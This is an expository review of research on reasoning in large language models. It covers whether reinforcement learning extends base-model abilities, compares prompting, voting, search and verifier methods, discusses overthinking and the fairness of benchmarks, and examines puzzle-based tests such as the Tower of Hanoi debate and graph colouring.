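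Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. They compared base or chat models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The trained versions were better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

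At large k, a model could get an AIME problem right by luck, because the answer is only a whole number. The researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. Guessing can't explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test. Training also doesn't always lower pass@k. A model distilled from R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, which suggests that imitating a stronger model can add something that reinforcement learning in these experiments did not.

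They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})),

where x is the problem and y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the answer. Low perplexity means that the base model finds the answer unsurprising. The trained model's answers to two AIME problems had low perplexity, and the researchers inferred that its reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

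That inference is weak because it rests on only two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens, while a solution can depend on a handful of them. If the base model gives 995 tokens of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 90% and the five crucial ones a probability of 1%, the answer's perplexity is 1.14, barely above the 1.11 it would have if every token had a probability of 90%. Yet the base model would make all five crucial choices only once in ten billion attempts.

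Other researchers, however, concluded that reinforcement learning can teach a model new abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites work on both sides, including *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). In the latter study, researchers taught a model individual functions that transform text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned to apply combinations it had not seen, including longer ones than it had practised. This is cleaner evidence than a mathematics benchmark can give, because the researchers knew exactly which skills the model had before reinforcement learning. However, the tasks were artificial and much simpler than competition problems.

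*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that could reconcile much of this. It argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps the model can already do, and that these improvements add up to solutions the base model could not reach. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete all 30 about once in 4.5 million attempts, so even pass@1024 is practically zero. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 21% of the time. Both sides would then be right, because training only made existing abilities more reliable, yet the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

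Pass@k failed to rise in the Tsinghua experiments partly because, under GRPO, a question has no effect on the model if every attempt at it fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the obstacle, since the problems that most require new reasoning provide no signal from which to learn it. The paper uses easier material to prepare the model for harder problems, and reports that this can take a model beyond its base. In a related case, DeepSeek's early attempts with small models brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, but larger base models succeeded.

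The latest of these studies, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), still describes the question as open. It intervened on a base model while the model worked on hard competition problems, to find out which of the trained model's choices account for the gain. Its subtitle, *A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make*, summarizes its proposed answer, which is consistent with the calculation about the five crucial tokens.

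The evidence supports a limited version of the Tsinghua result: for models of up to 32 billion parameters, the usual reinforcement learning of 2025 mainly made them more reliable at finding solutions their base models could already reach, and sometimes made them lose rare ones. It does not establish a general limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, and Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would overtake the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a pass@64 of 90.0% for R1 on the 2024 AIME but no such figure for its base model, so the published results cannot settle whether reinforcement learning took R1 beyond what its base model could solve. The solution of the unit distance problem does not settle the question either, because it does not show how much of the model's ability came from reinforcement learning.

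### How such training became standard

Because DeepSeek had published both the method and the trained model, other researchers could copy R1 quickly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quoted Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, who said R1 had been "quite influential". Alibaba's Qwen3 models followed the same general approach, as did revised algorithms such as Dr. GRPO and DAPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) devoted a chapter to reasoning models and described training with verifiable rewards as central to the systems of 2024 to 2026. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* called such training, typically with GRPO or DAPO, the standard way to improve mathematical reasoning.

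## Which methods for improving reasoning do surveys compare?

Reinforcement learning changes the model before anyone asks it a question. Surveys also cover dozens of methods that keep the model the same and change the prompt, the number of answers it generates or the software around it. Researchers developed many of these methods on short arithmetic problems, so one such problem can show how the main ones work.

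### How two surveys sort the methods

Anand and colleagues searched six databases, including IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar, with keywords such as "multi-hop reasoning" and "symbolic reasoning". They kept papers from the last five years, older ones if they were seminal, and preprints mainly if they were widely cited or later accepted. They rated each paper from poor to excellent on eight criteria, including experimental rigour, novelty, reproducibility and number of citations relative to its age. The citation criterion favours methods that are already popular.

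The survey's abstract lists nine paradigms: chain-of-thought, multi-hop (joining facts from several places), mathematical, commonsense, visual and temporal, code, retrieval, tool use, and reinforcement learning. The body has thirteen because it separates temporal from visual reasoning and adds multilingual, social and "meta-reasoning", in which a model plans or revises its own thinking. A table of publications by year totals 312 papers but is a poor guide to trends. It includes no chain-of-thought papers from before 2024, although the technique dates from 2022, and its rows for temporal and multilingual reasoning are identical, which looks like a copying error. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, but the survey wrongly says it started from a "randomly initialized base".

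Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, began with papers on arithmetic word problems and concentrated on those that cite the original chain-of-thought paper. They divide the methods by stage:

- **Generating steps.** The prompt that elicits the steps may come from a person, from an outside source or from the model itself.
- **Evaluating steps.** The model may check its own work, or a program or a second model may do so.
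- **Controlling the process.** The system may follow one chain to the end, combine several chains, or search among alternatives and go back when one fails.

A classification like this shows which part of the process each method changes, and therefore which methods someone could combine, but it can't show which method works best or whether combining two methods preserves the full gain from each. The boundaries between categories are also partly a matter of choice. Plaat and colleagues list voting under both evaluation and control, and a paper on solving mathematics problems by running code would fit at least three of Anand and colleagues' paradigms.

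### Writing out the steps

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make every day? She has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs to sell, so she makes $18.

The simplest method is to prompt the model to write intermediate reasoning steps. Plaat and colleagues report that this raised GPT-3's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 15.6% to 46.9%, but its score on ASDiv, another such set, rose only from 70.3% to 71.3%.

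The steps can still be wrong. Plaat and colleagues reproduce two failed solutions to the egg problem. In one, the model correctly works out that Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, but misinterprets the problem and sells those seven for $14. In the other, it sets up the right calculation, 2 × (16 − 4 − 3), but gets the arithmetic wrong and answers $26 instead of $18. Some methods correct only one of these two kinds of error.

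Researchers have proposed many refinements of the prompt. In least-to-most prompting, the model first splits the problem into smaller questions (how many eggs does Janet use, how many are left, what do they earn?) and then answers them in order. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. On eight models that ran without built-in reasoning, five techniques that asked for steps or worked examples beat a plain question by 3.9 to 4.7 percentage points, with no significant differences among the five. On four reasoning models, which already write out steps, none of the five changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points.

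### Sampling several answers and voting

*Self-consistency* means asking the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it on the assumption that different lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer. If three solutions to the egg problem end in $18, $26 and $18, the system returns $18. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% on GSM8K with one chain of reasoning per question and 74.4% with the most common answer from 40 chains.

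Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of five independent samples is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if three, four or five samples are right, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The vote therefore raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%, and 25 samples would raise it to about 85%. But if each sample is right only 40% of the time, a vote among five lowers accuracy to 32%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems in its tests. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens could identify those problems in advance. When there are more than two possible answers, a correct answer that appears 30% of the time can still win if the wrong samples are spread across many different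 answers.

Real samples are not independent, because a model that misreads "the remainder" once is likely to misread it again, and then $14 may win the vote. If all five samples repeat one answer 30% of the time and are otherwise independent as before, the majority is right with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.683, or about 66%, so the gain falls from eight points to six.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which describes lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes,

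N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of attempts and ρ the average correlation between the errors of any two. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the corresponding limit on the variance of the vote, which approaches p(1 − p)ρ as N grows instead of falling to zero. An obvious remedy is to give each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, but *Model Capability Dominates* reports that this did not work.

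A vote among different models can also fail because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers must have been lucky, since 15 models were choosing among only a few options.

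Reasoning can make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same network. On 500 competition mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. Wrong answers also matched more often with reasoning on across all five benchmarks and both model sizes. This did not make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems the model usually got wrong. In 280 comparisons across eight models, no vote that gave more weight to confident answers reliably beat a plain majority.

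### Searching among steps and scoring them

Voting compares finished solutions, whereas tree search chooses between possible next steps while the model is still working. In the tree-of-thoughts method, the model proposes several next steps in response to one prompt and rates them in response to another, and an ordinary search program selects which to pursue. For the egg problem, the model might propose "nine eggs to sell" and "seven eggs to sell". The program follows the step with the better rating and can return to the other later.

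This is more than the problem of Janet's eggs needs, but it is useful in puzzles where an early choice can make the solution unreachable. In the Game of 24, for example, the player must combine four numbers to make 24, and Plaat and colleagues report a success rate of 74% for tree-of-thoughts. They recommend an external program for such puzzles because an LLM often loses track of which branches it has tried. However, the program depends on the model's ratings, and a model that has misread the question may well rate the mistaken step "seven eggs to sell" above the correct one.

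A trained verifier can supply better ratings. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome verifier scores only the final answer. For example, a process reward model might give 0.95 to "Janet uses seven eggs" and 0.1 to "she sells those seven". Multiplying these scores gives the chain 0.095, compared with 0.855 for a correct chain whose two steps score 0.95 and 0.9. A system can use such scores to abandon a branch, choose among finished solutions or reward good steps during training.

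Training the verifier requires many steps labelled as right or wrong, which people are slow to label. Anand and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, which locates the errors automatically by tree search. A common shortcut is to have a model complete the solution many times from a given step and label the step by how often the final answer is right. This can mislabel steps, because a strong model may recover from an error or reach the right answer by luck. Verifiers of this kind, called process reward models, did only modestly well on DeltaBench, which tests whether models can find the faulty sections of long chains of thought.

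### Distillation, code and retrieval

Distillation, which DeepSeek used to make smaller versions of R1, trains a small model on a stronger model's solutions. After learning from solutions to thousands of problems like Janet's, the small model can answer the egg question with a single chain, without a vote or search. But filtering the solutions by their final answers lets through some that reach the right answer by accident, and the small model learns those too.

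The teacher's solutions also have to suit the student. Anand and colleagues cite a finding that models with up to 3 billion parameters struggle to learn from long chains of reasoning and do better with a mixture of short and long ones. In the Self-Taught Reasoner method, a model acts as its own teacher. It tries a set of problems, is given the correct answers to those it got wrong, and writes explanations that lead to those answers. It then trains on these explanations and its own correct solutions. According to Plaat and colleagues, a model trained this way scored 72% on a commonsense benchmark, comparable to a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

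Code execution leaves the arithmetic to a computer. The model writes a short program that sets eggs to 16, subtracts 3 and 4, and multiplies by 2, and a Python interpreter returns 18. This rules out the $26 error but not the $14 error, because the interpreter will still return 14 if the program multiplies the seven eggs Janet uses by 2. In early tests this approach scored 72% on GSM8K, more than much larger models that did their own arithmetic. Taking a vote among several programs can also guard against misreadings, unless all the programs share the same one.

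Retrieval helps when the problem lacks a needed fact. If Janet sold her eggs at today's market price, the system would have to look up the price and add it to the prompt. In the Self-Ask method, the model writes a follow-up question ("What do eggs cost today?") and a search engine answers it. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that need several documents, Anand and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.66 with repeated retrieval and 0.408 without any. They also describe a chemistry benchmark on which models struggled to combine the facts even when retrieval was perfect.

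### Overthinking

Most of these methods, like long chains of thought, gain accuracy by using more computation, and some of that computation is wasted. In *Stop Overthinking*, Sui, Chuang and colleagues (March 2025) asked reasoning models whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. R1 took 42 seconds to answer correctly, and QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, took 19. They use "overthinking" to mean writing unnecessarily elaborate reasoning, which takes extra time and money and can also lead to a wrong answer. OpenAI was then charging $60 per million tokens of o1's output, so a chain of 10,000 tokens cost 60 cents.

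Michael Saxon, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told IEEE Spectrum in May 2025 that training on problems with checkable answers had led reasoning models to treat every question as a complicated problem. Saxon and colleagues had the models estimate how many tokens they would need, then regularly told them how many were left. This was highly effective.

Sui and colleagues sort the remedies into six families. Two of them change the model by training: reinforcement learning with a reward for brevity, and fine-tuning on chains of different lengths. One version of the brevity reward gives a correct answer

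1 − αf(L),

where f grows with the length L and α sets the weight, and gives a wrong answer nothing. If αf(L) is 0.1 for a short solution to the egg problem and 0.3 for a rambling one, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.7. As long as αf(L) stays below 1, a long correct answer still earns more than a short wrong one.

Two other families change how the model writes its reasoning. One replaces the words with a few internal vectors, which saves tokens but leaves nothing for a person to read. The other adjusts the amount of reasoning as the model works, for example by stopping early on unpromising attempts. The last two families act on the question. One asks for brevity in the prompt, and the other sends easy questions to a cheaper model. Chain of Draft, for instance, asks for a few words per step, and Anand and colleagues report that it used as little as 7.6% of the usual tokens. They also warn that too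 tight a token budget can backfire.

More recent measurements suggest that having a chain of thought matters more than having a very long one. Preet and colleagues found that turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 then added between 0.48 and 2.10 points. This is limited evidence against long reasoning, because the models mostly stopped by themselves on these multiple-choice questions, using only 7% to 20% of the larger limit.

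The useful length of reasoning depends on the problem. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) proposes measuring overthinking within a single trace by cutting it at successive points, having the model answer from what it has written so far, and finding the shortest portion that gives the highest accuracy. If accuracy peaks at 90% after 2,000 tokens and falls to 85% by the end of the full 6,000, the last 4,000 tokens were wasted and lowered accuracy by five points. Finding that peak requires the answer key, so the measure gives an upper limit on what a real stopping rule could save.

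Reasoning models are also poor at deciding where to use tokens. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave models an exam in which one token budget had to cover questions of varying difficulty and value. The models did not divide the budget strategically. When prompted to plan first, they spread their tokens more evenly but still did not favour the questions worth the most points.

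### Are the reported gains comparable?

Anand and colleagues argue that progress is often hard to compare across paradigms, because a gain may come from the prompt, the retrieved documents, the verifier or the structure of the benchmark rather than from better reasoning. Plaat and colleagues give a similar warning, and their own summary table illustrates the problem by mixing absolute scores with improvements over baselines that use different models. The table also lists 70% on GSM8K for the phrase "Let's think step by step", although they explain in the text that this result included self-consistency voting.

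The choice of models alone can create an apparent effect. In *ReasonLab*, plain questions averaged 60.79% across all the models that received them, but 48.27% on the eight models without reasoning that received every technique. Step-by-step prompting scored 52.68% on those eight, a gain of 4.41 points, but it would seem harmful if compared with the 60.79% average. The program that reads the answers can also affect the scores. Some techniques have the model solve practice examples first, so a program that took the first answer in the text would grade an example instead of the question.

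The starting score matters too. In Althoubi's experiment on competition mathematics, voting among eight answers added 3.5 points for models without reasoning and 1.1 for those with it. That looks like a threefold difference, but the reasoning models had much less room to improve. Dividing each gain by the distance to a perfect score,

(accuracy with eight answers − accuracy with one) / (1 − accuracy with one),

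gives about 0.25 in both cases.

The warning is therefore justified for scores from different papers, but *ReasonLab* and Althoubi's experiment show that careful design can isolate the effect of one method. A fair comparison would use the same model version, questions, program for reading the answers, access to tools and documents, and total computation. It would also repeat each test often enough to separate a real difference from chance. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), for example, a system in which one model call reviews another's work solved 14 of 15 programming tasks with an average of 2,643 tokens, while longer reasoning solved 13 with an average of 4,137. The review system used substantially fewer tokens, but the difference of one task could easily be due to chance.

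Computation is the hardest thing to equalise. *CoT2-Meta* (2026) counts every call to a model, including those that verify, repair or manage the reasoning, so the computation used by a verifier is not left out. *Policy of Thoughts* (2026) compares total token budgets instead of the length of each answer. Its method may use 122,880 tokens per problem, and the rival, which generates 20 long answers and picks the best, may use 163,840. But its method also adjusts part of the network while working on a problem, and a token count does not include the computation needed for those adjustments.

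Distillation and trained verifiers raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because most of the work they require comes before the first question. Whether to count that work depends on what the comparison is for. For a company that will answer a billion questions, the work of training a small model may hardly matter. A researcher with 500 problems may do better to sample a large model several times and choose the most common answer.

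## How is logical reasoning tested, and how well do models do?

Logical problems are convenient for testing because a program can usually check the answer. Researchers have built many benchmarks from them, along with puzzles whose difficulty they can raise one step at a time. The results look contradictory, because reasoning models failed puzzles in 2025 that a patient person can solve by hand, while systems of the same kind proved conjectures in 2026 that had been open for decades.

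### What the tests ask for

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, survey 15 datasets and collections of datasets. They classify most of these as entailment or reading comprehension, but the tests require models to do five different things.

An entailment test gives a premise and a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the premise proves the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the hypothesis is neutral. In one item from ConTRoL, a dataset drawn from recruitment exams, the premise is that ten new television shows appeared in September: five sitcoms, three hour-long dramas and two news magazines. By January only seven were still on the air, five of them sitcoms. This premise proves the hypothesis that at least one of the cancelled shows was a drama, because all five sitcoms survived and only two of the three cancelled shows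 could have been news magazines. The hypothesis that a news magazine was cancelled would be neutral, because all three cancelled shows could have been dramas.

Some tests give a model a small set of facts and rules and ask whether a statement follows from them. For example, if Anne is tall and all tall people are kind, then Anne is kind. But these premises don't settle whether she is old. Such a statement counts as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption. The ProofWriter dataset includes versions for both assumptions.

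Some logical reasoning benchmarks use questions from exams written for people, such as the Chinese civil service exam (LogiQA) and the GMAT (ReClor). In one LogiQA question, investigators recruit twenty people born under Gemini who are willing to appear on television, find that all of them are unusually sociable, and conclude that star signs influence personality. The correct answer is that unsociable people would have refused to take part.

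Constraint puzzles, such as the ordering and grouping games from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT), require an arrangement that satisfies every condition. Mathematical tests range from the word problems in GSM8K to formal proofs.

The origin of a question affects what a score means. A program can generate new questions from logical rules without limit, whereas exam questions have often been on the internet for years. The survey's main table is unreliable about where questions come from. It lists ProofWriter and LogicNLI as exam-based, but the text describes LogicNLI as generated from rules and cites ProofWriter's paper as an example of rule-based data.

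Liu, Fu and colleagues report that LLMs do well on standard deduction benchmarks but struggle with longer chains of reasoning, unfamiliar material and changes in sentence structure. The deduction studies they cite date from 2022 and 2023, before the first reasoning models. A single score on a fixed benchmark doesn't show at what difficulty a model starts to fail, so researchers turned to puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules.

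### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, is the best-known study of this kind. It uses four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given arrangement.

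The study compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. It also tested o3-mini at two settings and a small model distilled from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models could not use tools. A simulator checked every move.

Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but every model scored close to zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at eight discs, which take 255. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote fewer tokens, even though they were well below their token limits. This effect was strongest in o3-mini.

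Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. It still failed at about the same puzzle size, and the same happened with Checker Jumping. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. The researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few in training. They conclude that reasoning models have not developed general problem-solving abilities.

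### Could the models have run out of room?

Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi become long very quickly. Before the largest of n discs can move, the n − 1 smaller ones must all be on the spare peg. Afterwards they have to move again, onto the largest. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1.

Adding one to both sides gives M(n) + 1 = 2(M(n − 1) + 1), so M(n) + 1 doubles with each added disc and M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767.

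*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, argues that the experiment's design caused the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 discs would exceed the 64,000-token limit. The last two columns below show a separate effect, the chance of a perfect run if a model gets each move right with a fixed probability.

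| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Perfect run at 99% per move | Perfect run at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Lawsen also found that Apple had tested models on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and had counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

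Apple's revised paper drops the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 discs. It also answers the objection about length by reporting when models made their first illegal move. The eight-disc solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the first illegal move typically came around move 40, before a model would have run out of room. With ten discs, it came within the first 100 moves or so. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well below the token limit and suggests that models choose to stop early, citing an output that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move. Output limits therefore account for the failures on the largest towers but not for those at seven or eight discs.

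The program-writing test shows that models know the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they can carry it out. In Apple's experiment, models still failed when the prompt included the algorithm. In both sets of results, models have trouble executing a known procedure over many steps, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

### Small errors over many moves

A model that errs at a constant rate will seem to collapse suddenly. If p is the probability of getting one move right and P(n) the probability of a perfect run with n discs, then

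P(n + 1) = p × P(n)²,

because an extra disc means solving the smaller tower twice and making one more move. Repeated squaring takes a high probability close to zero within a few steps. In the table, a model that is right 99% of the time falls from 73% at five discs to 8% at eight, although its skill at any single move has not changed.

However, a constant error rate can't explain all of Apple's results. A first error around move 40 implies an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disc puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude almost always solved it. The error rate must therefore have risen as the tower grew. Random token selection wasn't the main cause of the errors either, since R1's accuracy still collapsed at eight discs when the researchers made it always choose its most probable token.

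*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this sort of arithmetic to argue, more hopefully, that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the score on a test with a few steps, but it extends the length of task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. The paper describes the limits it measured as facts about current LLMs, which further training might change, rather than inherent properties of transformers.

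### What later replications found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials for each puzzle size. To reduce the effect of answer length, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still failed with about eight or more discs. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling with four or more. They made mostly legal moves but went back and forth endlessly.

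The results on River Crossing were quite different. On solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, making up to 200 correct moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work, so the length of the solution was clearly not what made these puzzles hard.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 played the Tower of Hanoi move by move in a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. The models no longer had to remember where the discs were, but their performance collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They fell into loops, often repeating the same moves when they returned to an earlier position.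 The study was small, with one run per setting, and the models that played move by move did not have a reasoning mode switched on.

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved a far larger puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, using GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model that is not a reasoning model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they report that the system made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The software discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were often wrong, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes.

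If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the probability that it wins by a margin of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of a perfect million-move run is about 99.9%. With p = 0.99, that chance falls to about 34%. Without voting, a model that errs once in a thousand moves would have practically no chance of a perfect run. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true here. When the model was run twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong in both runs. A few moves were hard to settle, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

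When Meyerson and colleagues added discs, the error rate per move stayed about the same, unlike in Apple's experiment. Apple's models failed in one test even though they had the strategy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed even with short requests. GPT-4.1-mini had both the strategy and a fresh prompt for every move. The studies used different prompts and models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a long record of earlier moves makes the next one less reliable, and that a model without a fixed strategy can fail even when each request is short. *LEAD* (2026) tests this more directly. It supplies the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and has the model write out the position after every move, which separates errors in choosing a move from errors in tracking the pieces.

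### A retest in 2026

The broadest retest, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026), tested six models on nine puzzles at five or more levels of difficulty. The puzzles included Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring and three of Apple's four. GPT-5 Pro was right in about 80% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the original debate, was well behind.

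Progress was uneven across puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved every level of Boolean satisfiability, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, while most other models failed from the third level on. But it failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved Sudoku at the easiest level, and no other model solved any.

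Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually with difficulty, so an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But they estimate the chance of success as p raised to the number of steps, and for the Tower of Hanoi that formula gives an abrupt collapse however the model picks its moves. The scoring also has flaws. It counts running out of tokens as collapse, so Lawsen's objection applies here too, and the program that checks Checker Jumping would accept an illegal jump over a piece of the player's own colour. A worked example in the paper stops one pour short of its target. The ranking of models is probably sound, since all six faced the same tests, but the exact levels at which they failed are less reliable.

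### Invented edges

Failures on long puzzles don't show whether a model can reason well when the answer is short. Graph colouring can test this. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges, and the task is to colour the points so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The answer is short because it only has to name a colour for each point, so a solution for eight points takes eight words.

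Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their main set had 500 graph-colouring problems with eight points and four colours, and 306 of them had a solution. Each model got every problem five times in mathematical form and five times as a story about friends who do not want to wear the same colour of shirt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the solvable mathematical problems wrong and more than 20% of the solvable stories. At their highest settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors on the mathematical version. In 2,500 attempts each at the story version, o3-mini made two errors and Grok 3 Mini made five.

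In most of the errors, the model declared a solvable problem impossible. The chains of thought showed that this was often because the model had added an edge that was not in the prompt. For example, suppose there are three colours and four points, A, B, C and D, with every pair joined except C and D. Giving C and D the same colour solves the problem. If a model adds an edge between C and D, all four points are joined to one another and need four colours. The model then answers "impossible", which is correct for the graph with the extra edge but not for the one in the prompt.

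Heyman and Zylberberg checked how many of the false "impossible" answers would have been right if the invented edges had existed. This was true of 33 out of 39 for R1 on the mathematical version and 15 out of 16 for Gemini on the story, but only 17 out of 143 for Grok at its low setting, so invented edges are not the whole explanation. Models most often invented an edge between the last two points in the list, which were numbers 6 and 7 in the mathematical version and George and Heather in the story.

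Because a chain of thought can be unfaithful, the researchers looked for evidence that did not depend on it. They generated solvable graphs in which adding an edge between points 6 and 7 would make the problem impossible. If models tend to invent that edge, they should do worse on these graphs than on others with as many edges. Nearly all the models did worse. This is stronger evidence than reading the chains, because the supposed tendency predicts errors in the final answers.

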